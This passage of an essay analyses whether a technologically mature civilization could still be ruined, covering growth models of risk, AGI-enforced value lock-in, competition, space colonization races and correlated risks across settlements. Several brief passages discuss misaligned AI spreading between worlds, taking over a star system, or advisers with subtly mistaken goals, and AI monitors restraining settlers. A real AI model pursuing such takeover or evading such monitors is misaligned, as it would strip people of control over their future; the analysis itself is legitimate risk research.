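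Thorstad doubts that consumption is the main cause of existential risk. Consumption does cause climate change, but most people who think the total risk is high worry more about engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, which come from advances in technology. Technology cannot simply replace consumption in the formula, because it is an input to both sectors in this model, and a result proved for outputs may not hold for inputs.

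He also doubts that more workers and research can always buy safety. No amount of labour could deflect a large asteroid with present technology. Inventing a way to do it might raise the risk, since people could use the same technology to steer asteroids towards Earth for mining or war. Societies may also fail to allocate resources optimally, because safety is a global public good that each country prefers others to pay for, and because politicians with short terms neglect the distant future.

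Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that technology raises the risk directly. *A* is now the level of technology and also the most that society could consume. Society chooses a fraction *x* of this to consume and gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky production. Its consumption is *Ax*, and its risk per year is

δ*A*^α^*x*^β^.

Here α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β how strongly restraint lowers it. The model requires β to be greater than α, so a society with improving technology can always become safer by keeping its consumption constant and devoting all the gains to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It does meet his objection about consumption, but his asteroid example still counts against it, because β may not exceed α if making things safer creates enough new danger.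 In that case, they say, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, a society that consumes a hundred times as much gets only a tenth of the benefit from a further 1% increase, while the value of survival levels off near a maximum. The society therefore keeps spending more on safety until the risk has also fallen to about a tenth of its earlier level. The chance of surviving forever is positive only if γ is greater than 1, and 1.5 is a standard estimate. In an illustrative simulation, the risk is about 0.1% per year today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines, which gives a chance of long-term survival of about 65%. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous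 years.

### What the growth models imply for maturity

These results rely on technology growing without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if growth stops at any level where some state risk remains, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. They have in mind a society that stagnates early, but technological maturity is also a kind of stagnation, at a very high level. The value of *q* depends on how far the risk has fallen by the time growth stops.

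In their simulation, the risk falls slowly. A 50% chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per century. With their formula and parameters, reaching this level takes about 3,650 years of growth at 2% a year, by which time the economy could produce about 5 × 10³¹ times as much as today. Even if humanity had settled all the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, each system would need an economy several billion times as large as today's world economy. People would consume only about one part in 10¹⁹ of what they could produce and give up the rest for safety. With γ at 2, the economy would still have to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁸.

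Such figures are not reliable forecasts, because they come from applying a simple model far outside the conditions that suggested its parameters. They do show that wealth and caution might not make the risk extremely low. The model is pessimistic in assuming that better technology always raises the risk unless society makes sacrifices. If some mature technologies protect a civilization with little sacrifice, the risk could be much lower.

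The conclusion changes if the danger comes from developing technology. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's original draft, imagined growth halting for a thousand years. In the model, the risk would stay constant, but the commenter expected it to drop nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The 2024 paper allows for this by including the speed of technological progress, raised to a power ζ, in its risk formula. If society's level of restraint is fixed, faster progress leaves the total risk unchanged when ζ is 1, because each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives. Faster progress raises the total when ζ is above 1 and lowers it when ζ is below 1. For any positive ζ, this kind of risk disappears when progress stops, so a mature civilization would face none of it.

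Both kinds of risk presumably exist. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces a passage adding that this rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk. A mature civilization has almost no technological growth left, so it has to control any remaining state risk by other means.

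Every version of the model that includes a policy response assumes an optimal one. The planner may discount the future heavily, but acts for the whole society and responds correctly to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their conclusions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that humanity invests far less in AI safety than a benevolent planner would, which gives some reason to doubt that policy will be optimal. A mature civilization might do better, but the models assume that it acts like a single planner and do not explain why it would.

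### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Any argument for a very small risk might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), whose argument Bostrom adopts, point out that the chance of a mistake can easily exceed the risk that the argument reports. The overall probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe | analysis sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | analysis flawed) × P(flawed).

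Suppose an analysis estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the analysis is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the estimated risk.

Bostrom's example of such an error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in that one.

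The same reasoning applies to his suggestion that subsequent ruination is perhaps "extremely low" in probability if humanity gets the setup right. This suggestion rests on informal arguments about a kind of civilization that nobody has observed. If there is a 5% chance that these arguments fail, and a 20% chance of ruin if they do, *q* is at least 1%, however small the risk would be if they were sound. For *q* to be as low as one in a million, the chance that they fail could be at most five in a million. The doubts about permanent vulnerabilities and the limits of foresight make such confidence hard to justify.

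Several arguments help most when they fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance that a single mistake defeats all three, the combined risk is about one in a thousand. Bostrom's reasons share assumptions. For instance, if a civilization's superintelligent advisers had subtly mistaken goals, its foresight and many of its defences might fail together.

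One could count the fall of a civilization with such advisers as flawed realization, because it did not get the setup right. That keeps *q* low, but only by moving the danger to another class. A better reply is that the argument concerns how confident we should be today. The actual risk might be tiny, and a mature civilization might have good evidence that it is. But an estimate of what survival is worth has to use the probability that present evidence supports. Even so, raising *q* from one in a billion to 1% lowers the expected value of reaching good maturity by only about 1%, unless ruin is much worse than extinction.

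A mature civilization would have to take the possibility of error more seriously, because it would rely on its own analyses repeatedly. If it did something irreversible once a century, each time based on an analysis with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal flaw, the accumulated risk would almost certainly ruin it within a billion years.

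## Whether good institutions and values can last

Bostrom's singleton argument is one reason a mature civilization might act like the single planner in the growth models. If maturity without a singleton always leads to irreversible decay, any civilization that has avoided flawed realization must have a singleton, and can therefore coordinate to prevent later ruin.

### What the singleton argument proves

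The conclusion follows from the premise, but Bostrom does not claim that the premise is true. If some civilizations without a singleton can do well for a very long time, they have good prospects at maturity, but the argument does not show that they can coordinate.

Oddly, the argument supports a low *q* most strongly when a lack of coordination is most dangerous. Suppose half of all mature civilizations have a singleton and a 2% chance of later ruin. If the other half are certain to decay, they count as flawed realizations, which *q* excludes, so *q* is 2%. If they instead have a 60% chance of decay, and this is low enough for their prospects to count as good, *q* is 31%. Yet 69% of mature civilizations avoid both ruin and decay in the second case, compared with 49% in the first.

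A singleton may not be the only way to escape destructive competition. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks a world government might prevent this, but so might strong coordination among independent powers. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They policed the scheme themselves. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life until farmers had ships that could reach them.

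If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these safeguards, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each factor assumes that the safeguards before it are absent. Assadi gives no figures. If each factor is 50%, the product is 12.5%. To bring it below 1% with three equal factors, one has to be about 79% confident in each safeguard. A mature civilization would also need at least one of them to hold for as long as it might last. However, an evolutionary future need not be a bad one, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be.

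Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists among a singleton's defining powers the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton in this sense cannot fall to rebels or conquerors, because an order that fell to them would not have been a singleton. This is true by definition and does not show whether any real government could have such a power. Bostrom thinks outside adversaries may be the main danger after maturity, so he evidently does not expect every mature civilization to have this power.

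His argument about ruination requires only a weaker kind of singleton, one that can solve coordination problems when the civilization reaches maturity. Such a singleton could later break up. Assadi notes that a world government might rule for a million years, only a thousandth of the billion years Earth may remain habitable, before dissolving into competing states. A faction could also seize the government and use its surveillance system against anyone who tried to restore the old order. Or the government could stay united and make a fatal mistake. Even the stronger definition covers only threats to the singleton itself, so a singleton could keep its power forever and still destroy most of what is valuable.

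A singleton's break-up counts as an ephemeral realization if the way the singleton was founded made the break-up practically inevitable, and as subsequent ruination if it had a good chance of holding together. Either way, the loss could be permanent, since Bostrom thinks the transition to technological maturity may be humanity's last and best chance to form a singleton.

### How values could be made permanent

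In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a detailed case for permanence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people can. They call a feature of civilization locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply, leaving far fewer outcomes with a significant probability. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing within a narrow range.

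Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, summarizes how their proposal would work in a world with one dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

1. The dominant power builds an AGI that understands the constitution, however complex it is, and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AGI behaves, in several places. A disaster in one place then cannot destroy them all.
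3. The AGIs that do the daily work keep learning, which might change their goals. The dominant power therefore reloads the original AGI from time to time to check them. Forethought compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.
4. All military and police robots obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. They also watch for anyone trying to build robots that would not obey it.

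The copies can stay exact because computers can correct errors. Suppose a computer compares eleven copies once a year, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote gets a bit wrong only if it has flipped in at least six copies, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ per check. For ten trillion bits checked over a billion years, the chance of even one uncorrected error is about five in a trillion. This calculation assumes, as Eubanks did for backup drives, that errors are independent, but a flaw in the checking software or in the original AGI would affect every copy.

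If no single power is dominant, rivals could solve what Assadi calls a commitment problem by building AGIs that they all trust to enforce a treaty between them. Without such enforcement, two states might agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war but still be unable to settle on a 60–40 division of the disputed resources, because the stronger state could use its larger share to make new demands.

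The machine may be hard to trust. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest about an imaginary disarmament treaty. Contestants had to write software that appeared to identify nuclear weapons correctly but also confirmed fakes, so that a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a weapon. AGIs might be much better at finding such tricks, but also better at designing them.

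Forethought expects technological maturity to remove much of what has destabilized past regimes. There would be no new inventions to disrupt them, and better prediction would prevent most mistakes and environmental disasters. Leaders could also prevent rebellion unless someone had deliberately limited their power to do so. Disruption from outside is harder to rule out. According to Assadi, Finnveden points out that the coordination problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

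Forethought adds several ways people could make their values last. Rulers might live indefinitely. If Stalin could have copied his mind onto computers, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Rulers could also design their successors, or a whole population that sincerely approves of the regime and never needs watching. And people might modify their own minds so that no evidence could change a particular belief.

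A regime would not need all these powers at the start. It might first secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. Twenty-seven such stages would cover more than a billion years. If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 25%, and at 99% it is 76%. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so keeping the chance of success constant requires the risk per year to halve each time, which is an optimistic assumption.

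### Why the past may be a poor guide

A common objection is that almost nothing in history has lasted. Forethought replies that past change doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball still settles in one slot. Until now, people have died, have been unable to fully control what the next generation valued, and have been unable to build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their death. Technology might remove all three limits.

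This reply shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it does not show that change will stop. Forethought gives the liberalism of the US Constitution, which has survived in modified form for almost 240 years, as an example of values that may already be on the way to lasting. A record of that length is strong evidence only against risks above about 1.2% per year, and the rest of the case depends on institutions that nobody has built.

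*Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes its author's earlier discussion of societies lasting billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy" and partly based on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* answers some of this criticism by describing a mechanism for lock-in. But it is harder to show that a system would have no unknown flaws than to describe how it could keep its values for a billion years.

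Forethought estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. About two thirds would remain to be resolved in later centuries, and both further improvement and ruin could contribute to it.

The mechanisms also work equally well for good and bad values. If they preserve an excellent constitution, they lower *q*. If they preserve a tyranny that already exists when humanity reaches maturity, they produce a flawed realization and lower *p*. If a tyrant seizes a good civilization later and uses the same mechanisms to stay in power, the result is subsequent ruination. Forethought thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the values such a takeover preserves could be especially bad.

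### Drift

Values can change even if nobody plans it and the new values have no advantage. Each generation learns its values imperfectly from the one before, and small differences add up. If a civilization's values moved one unit in a random direction every century, they would typically be about 3,000 units from where they started after ten million centuries. Regularly comparing them with a fixed original would stop the differences from accumulating. Assadi notes that AGIs need not age or die, and that it may be possible to reset one whose goals have changed.

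A mature civilization that wants to prevent its values from drifting may be able to do so. The case is harder when people welcome each change. They may see every step as moral progress and so have no reason to restore the original values, even though the result would have horrified their ancestors. Whether this is ruin or progress depends on which values are correct.

### Competition

Competition changes values in a particular direction. Assadi gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win conflicts over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but over thousands of years farming spread to nearly everyone, and no one had to prefer it for this to happen.

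Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raised the same concern about advanced minds, and Assadi describes how it could happen to minds that run on computers. Such minds could be easy to copy and modify, so they could evolve very quickly. Those that worked harder, or feared failure more, might earn more and make more copies of themselves. Traits with no economic use would gradually disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi attributes to Bostrom, these traits might include consciousness.

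Over such long periods, even a small disadvantage in growth can reduce a majority to a tiny minority. Suppose that 99% of a population spends some of its resources on art and leisure, and therefore grows 1% more slowly each century than the other 1%. After a hundred thousand years, the artistic group makes up about 0.4% of the total.

Assadi describes two ways this could become permanent. Competition might reach a stable state in which the winning practices stay advantageous forever. It might also change what people want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose something their ancestors would have rejected.

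The end of technological progress has opposite effects in the arguments for permanence and for decay. Forethought expects it to make a regime more stable, because no new inventions will upset the balance of power. Assadi expects it to strengthen selection, because the most competitive practices will have time to spread. While technology is changing quickly, no practice stays advantageous long enough to take over. He adds that once growth in wealth reaches its limits, population growth might push incomes back down until people have little to spend on anything except survival.

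Both effects seem plausible, but under different conditions. If one authority can restrict competition, fixed technology makes that easier, but where no authority can, it gives selection time to change institutions and values. How power is divided at maturity therefore matters more than whether technology has stopped changing.

People with good values might still win in open competition. Assadi describes a strategy in which they compete as hard as anyone in the short run, and start to live by their values once they are safe from rivals. This requires that they be willing to wait a very long time, and that they have a defensive advantage that eventually makes competition unnecessary. Their values must also survive the competitive period unchanged, which seems easier for AGIs with fixed goals than for people.

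### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models space colonization as a race. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists vary in their values, and each colony makes its own decisions.

If each generation of seeds travels a distance *x* and the time from one generation to the next is *T*, the frontier advances at a speed of *x*/*T*. The number of new oases that one colony can expect its seeds to reach is

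*G* = *R*/(*CA*),

where *R* is the colony's resources at launch after fixed costs, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey on average.

If *G* is greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonists can launch sooner or aim farther. Fewer of their seeds will succeed, but they can still increase in number while pulling ahead of the others, and their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until the frontier moves at the highest speed at which *G* is still 1. Each colony then launches a huge number of seeds, and on average only one founds a new colony. A colony that spends part of *R* on anything else has to launch fewer seeds or wait longer, so it falls behind.

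This is the race that burns up resources in Bostrom's scheme. Hanson also finds that the wave could leave vast resources unused, because colonists behind the frontier would hurry to catch up with it instead of starting slow projects with what remained. The unused resources might be less of a permanent loss than the burnt ones if someone with better aims could later settle the abandoned regions.

In the model, selection works only over many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson assumes short journeys and therefore many generations, while a civilization that sends probes over very long distances would need few generations and limited resources. If the fastest colonists have a 10% advantage in each generation, their numbers relative to the rest grow by only a third over three generations, but by a factor of about 10⁴¹ over a thousand. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours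 of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If so, a civilization could claim most of what it can reach before selection has had much effect.

The race also starts only if nobody prevents it. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) writes that what the frontier will be like depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A government may be unable to catch competing seeds once they have left at close to the speed of light.

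Each of these processes could belong to either class of existential risk, depending on the civilization's condition at maturity.

| Process | Ephemeral realization | Subsequent ruination |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The civilization has no means of keeping its values, or no wish to use them | It has a reliable safeguard, which later fails |
| Competition between minds | Rivals already compete without limits, and nobody can restrain them | An authority or treaty restrains them, but later breaks down |
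| Race to claim space | The race has begun or nobody can prevent it | The civilization can prevent the race, but later allows it to start |

Bostrom's examples of erosion through competition belong in the middle column, because he assumes the civilization is already fractured when it reaches maturity. The same mechanisms still contribute to *q* to the extent that a civilization could hold together at first and fracture later.

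### Stability and correction

A system that prevents drift and rebellion also preserves any mistake in the values it protects. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on what to ask for, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was dismal. He concludes that it is very important to preserve and improve our ability to recognize what is valuable and to steer the future accordingly.

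Forethought describes several ways permanence could end moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, immortality would remove one of its causes, as would designing children to share their parents' views. A dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. Yet people who could make their values permanent might think it reckless not to, because a fascist regime might otherwise take over.

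One compromise is to protect a procedure for changing values instead of a fixed list of them. The original US Constitution protected slavery, but it also included a procedure for amendments, which Americans used to abolish slavery after a civil war. Forethought includes values that contain a procedure for their own revision among those that might persist. But the procedure could itself contain a mistake, and opponents could use it to introduce something worse.

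A simple model shows how the two dangers compare. Let *m* be the chance that the founding values contain a serious mistake. While the civilization remains open to change, it finds and corrects such a mistake at a rate of *k* per century. It also permanently loses its good values, or its chance of reaching them, at a rate of *l* per century. If it stays open for *t* centuries and then makes its values permanent, the chance that those values are good is

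*e*⁻ˡᵗ(1 − *me*⁻ᵏᵗ).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding permanent loss while open, and the second is the chance that no mistake remains. The table uses a 30% chance of a mistake, a correction rate of 1% per century, and a loss rate of one in a million per century.

| Time open to change | Chance of ending with good values |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 10,000 years | 89% |
| 80,000 years | 99.9% |
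| 10 million years | 90% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 22,000 |

With these numbers, the best time to close is after about 80,000 years. Closing immediately preserves too many mistakes, and staying open for a billion years almost guarantees that the civilization loses its good values. The delay itself does little harm in comparison, since Bostrom considers even several million years brief relative to the whole future.

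The rates are invented, and other values can give a different answer. If the rate of loss were above about 0.43% per century, the civilization would do best to close at once. The model also assumes that every mistake has the same chance of discovery and that closing works perfectly. Some mistakes might be much harder to find, and a civilization that had found none for 80,000 years would not know whether any remained. A civilization could reduce *l* by keeping protected records of its earlier values and by making large changes slow and reversible, but these measures might also reduce *k*.

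Rigidity also affects *p* and *q* differently. If the civilization in the table closes at maturity, its *q* may be close to zero, but it has a 30% chance of having made a serious mistake permanent, which is a flawed realization and lowers *p*. If it stays open, it can still correct the mistake, so *p* can be higher, but it can also lose its good values later, which raises *q*. Judging by *q* alone would therefore always favor the rigid civilization, even when the open one had a better chance of a good future.

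## Whether spreading through space lowers the risk

A mature civilization might also avoid ruin by living in many places. Bostrom argues that once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies, no disaster confined to one planet can destroy it. He is right, and a handful of colonies would be enough. But some disasters could spread from one colony to all the others, and every new colony is another place where such a disaster could start.

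### How backups work

Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on it, and the disasters are independent. The chance that every planet is struck in the same century is then 1% with two planets and one in 100 million with eight. If survivors always resettle the lost planets before the next century begins, eight planets are enough for a 90% chance of lasting a billion years.

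These odds depend heavily on people resettling lost planets. If nobody did, the last of eight planets would fail after about 2,600 years on average, and the last of a hundred billion after only about 25,000 years.

With resettlement, the number of planets only has to grow with the logarithm of time for humanity to have some chance of lasting forever. Ord made this point in a 2025 comment on Jordan Stone's forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Suppose a civilization has two planets after ten centuries, four after a hundred and six after a thousand. Its risk in century *t* is then 1/*t*², and these risks have a finite sum. After a billion years, it would need only fourteen planets.

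All of this assumes that each settlement's risk is independent of the others'. In *The Precipice*, Ord contrasts independent risks, such as asteroid impacts, with correlated risks, which strike many or all settlements together. He thinks disease, war, tyranny and the lock-in of bad values are partly correlated, since trouble on one planet makes it somewhat more likely on the others. He considers misaligned AI and vacuum collapse almost completely correlated. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a disaster has a one in a thousand chance per century of striking every planet at once, planets beyond the third add little safety.

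Thorstad's doubt that people will settle space soon enough matters less for *q* than correlated risks do, because a mature civilization could settle space quickly. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, accepts that a misaligned AI or a pernicious ideology could travel between worlds as information, even if nobody could physically attack those worlds. It questions whether a misaligned AI would reach every world, since a transmission also needs a receiver.

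Because the dangerous program needs a receiver to let it in, spreading through space could lower the risk a great deal. If each of a hundred settlements independently had a 90% chance of letting the program in, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 38,000. However, settlements with a common origin might run the same software and consult the same advisers, so a message that fooled one could fool them all. An AI that had taken over one star system might also use force against the others, in which case they would need to be able to defend themselves.

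### Ord's planet model

In a comment on Stone's post, Ord also adds an effect that his earlier work left out. Some correlated risks grow with the number of settlements, because any settlement could cause the disaster. If people settled 100 billion star systems, the civilization would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century.

He illustrates the trade-off with a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization on every planet. Unless all planets fail in the same century, the survivors restore the rest. With *n* planets, the total risk per century is

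1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ)(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

The first bracket is the chance that at least one planet escapes local disaster, and the second is the chance that no planet destroys them all. The last column of the table extends the model to value by giving the average number of planet-centuries the civilization completes before it ends, ignoring the time that lost planets stand empty.

| Planets | Total risk per century | Planet-centuries before the end |
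|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 1% | 198 |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 860,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 995,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 580,000 |

The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. The chance that all six fail separately is about one in a million, and the chance that one of them destroys everything is about six in a million. With about 105,000 planets, the risk is as high as it is with one.

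Settling more planets also creates more value per century, so the safest number of planets isn't necessarily the best. But in this model, expanding beyond a handful of planets adds almost nothing to expected value. A hundred planets last about 10,000 centuries on average, and 10,000 planets last about 100 centuries, so both produce about a million planet-centuries. Ord remarks that in the worst case, settling other star systems might not increase expected value at all.

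Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, and they are too high for a very long future. Even at its safest, the civilization lasts only about 14 million years on average, and its chance of lasting a billion years is about 4 in 10³¹. For even odds of lasting a billion years, each planet's chance of destroying all the others would have to be below about 8 in a billion per century, and the best number of planets would be nine. For the same odds in a galaxy with 100 billion settlements, each settlement's chance of destroying all the others would have to be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ per century. Even keeping the total risk from all settlements at 1% per century would require a chance of 10⁻¹³ per settlement.

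Ord notes that the actual probability has to be this low, but nobody needs to be equally confident that it is. If the settlements all rely on the same argument that some technology is harmless, the argument is either sound or flawed for all of them, so adding settlements does not make it more likely to be flawed.

### Who can cause a disaster

Ord's model treats every planet as a separate source of galaxy-wide danger, but several planets could share a government that decides which experiments and weapons to allow. Ord suspects that doubling the number of independently governed star systems might double the chance that someone triggers a vacuum collapse, while doubling the population of one system would not. A well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen. If a million planets had only ten governments, each with a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such a catastrophe,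 the total risk from this source would be one in 100,000 per century instead of 63%.

Ord has long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution that forbids hostile acts, preparations for them and improper seizures of territory. This would not remove every danger that grows with the number of settlements. If a permitted machine has some small chance of a catastrophic accident, a billion such machines bring nearly a billion times the risk, even when everyone running them is careful and well-intentioned. Common rules can also make settlements more likely to fail together. A reader of Stone's post worried that making star systems safe in the same way would leave less room for different ways of flourishing.

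Most settlements might also have no power to harm the rest. Ord suggests that some could have no people and only collect energy or produce happiness, while others could be low-tech utopias. People could also live in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect the world outside. If only six of a million planets could cause a galaxy-wide disaster, the risk from this source would be six in a million, the same as for a civilization of six planets. The civilization would still enjoy nearly all the benefits of its size. But some mechanism would have to keep the harmless settlements harmless for as long as the civilization lasted, and whoever controlled that mechanism would be powerful enough to need safeguards too.

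### Stone's argument for near-certain ruin

Stone's post is much more pessimistic than Ord's comment. Stone divides dangers by how far they reach. Asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war threaten a civilization on one planet, while supernovae and giant flares threaten one that occupies only a few star systems. He then lists dangers that might destroy a civilization of any size, and for each he guesses the probability that it is possible and the probability that it would end a galactic civilization if it happened. Lukas Finnveden, co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, went through the same list in a comment.

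| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilization | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilization could probably find and destroy them |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Knows little about it |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | May be impossible to trigger, but could still matter a lot |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Knows little about it |
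| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 50% seems high |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | Knows little about it |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | Knows little about it |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | A real concern, but need not spread everywhere |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence probably has the advantage |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defence probably has the advantage |

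Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. The self-replicating machines are probes that build copies of themselves from local materials, and someone could program them to destroy every civilization they find.

Stone thinks the list is extremely likely to contain a real danger. Multiplying his two guesses for each item, and treating the items as independent, gives a 99.6% chance that at least one is both possible and capable of ending a galactic civilization. But the three items with the highest products, self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, all depend on attack being stronger than defence. If that assumption is wrong, the figure falls to about 74%. It falls further, to about 52%, if the speculative physics is given 1%, which Stone calls a conservative guess, and social collapse is left out. Nearly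 all of that 52% comes from vacuum decay.

Stone's 50% estimate for vacuum decay, based on a survey, is also disputed. Finnveden objected that the figure concerned whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The survey gave a significantly lower probability that any technology could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

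There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Stone collected 100 threats from space and counted how many scientists had discovered in each decade. The rate of discovery seems to have passed its peak, but he still assumes he has listed fewer than half of the dangers to a galactic civilization. The count is weak evidence either way, since it mostly covers natural threats to Earth, and a superintelligent civilization might discover or invent quite different ones.

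Even if a galaxy-ending danger is possible, it does not follow that anyone will trigger it. Stone argues that someone almost certainly will, given enough star systems and enough time, even if the chance in each system is tiny. He therefore thinks people should not travel to other stars until they have a system of government that can spread with the settlers and stop any of them from causing such a disaster.

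Finnveden expects people to solve the problem if it is real. Settling other stars is so hard and slow that very capable AI will probably exist first, and AI monitors could travel with the settlers and keep them from doing anything catastrophic. Stone also hopes for a solution, but worries about a hasty mission launched before one is ready. If its crew kept spreading, someone would have to catch up with them to make the civilization safe.

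Dan Keys, another commenter, pointed out that the post's title could mean either that more than half of all large, advanced civilizations destroy themselves or that, probably, almost all of them do. Keys agreed with the first, weaker claim but thought it changed little. On the usual assumptions, a *q* of a little over 50% would only about halve the value of reaching maturity safely. Stone's cumulative argument supports a figure close to 100% if the dangers are real, although he explained that by "probably" he meant just over 50%. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

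### When small chances do not add up to certainty

Stone's claim that any chance above zero eventually becomes a certainty is true if the chance does not keep shrinking towards zero. If it does, whether the claim holds depends on whether the risks have a finite sum, as for a single civilization, but the sum now includes the risk to every settlement in every century.

Suppose the number of settlements doubles every century and the total risk starts at 1%. If each settlement's own risk falls by 60% a century, the total falls by 20% a century. The risks then add up to 5%, which leaves about a 95% chance of surviving forever. If each settlement's risk falls by only 40% a century, the total rises by 20% a century, and the chance of lasting 25 centuries is below 1%. Growth at this pace would fill 100 billion star systems in about 37 centuries, so the hardest period would come early. Once the number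 of settlements levels off, any steady percentage fall in the risk per settlement also lowers the total risk.

Adding settlements might also add no risk, because each one's chance of causing a galaxy-wide disaster could be zero. Michael St. Jules, another commenter, suspected that Stone was treating the events as more independent than they are. He compared the situation to flipping a coin that might have heads on both sides. If it does, no number of flips will produce tails. Similarly, the laws of physics either allow every settlement to trigger vacuum decay or allow none to. If there is a 40% chance that nobody can cause any galaxy-wide disaster, the chance of escaping one is at least 40% even with a trillion settlements.

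Stone replied that a galactic civilization could not easily tell a coin that always lands heads from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. This is a serious problem for the civilization, which has to decide how many precautions to take, but someone estimating *q* only needs to give each possibility a probability and average over them.

### Outrunning a disaster

Even a disaster that spreads at the speed of light takes time to cross space. The commenter Jelle Donders suggested that a civilization could protect itself from total extinction by sending probes in opposite directions, because probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed. Keys corrected him. Under special relativity, two probes that each leave at 70% of the speed of light move at about 94% of it relative to each other, so a signal from one can still reach the other.

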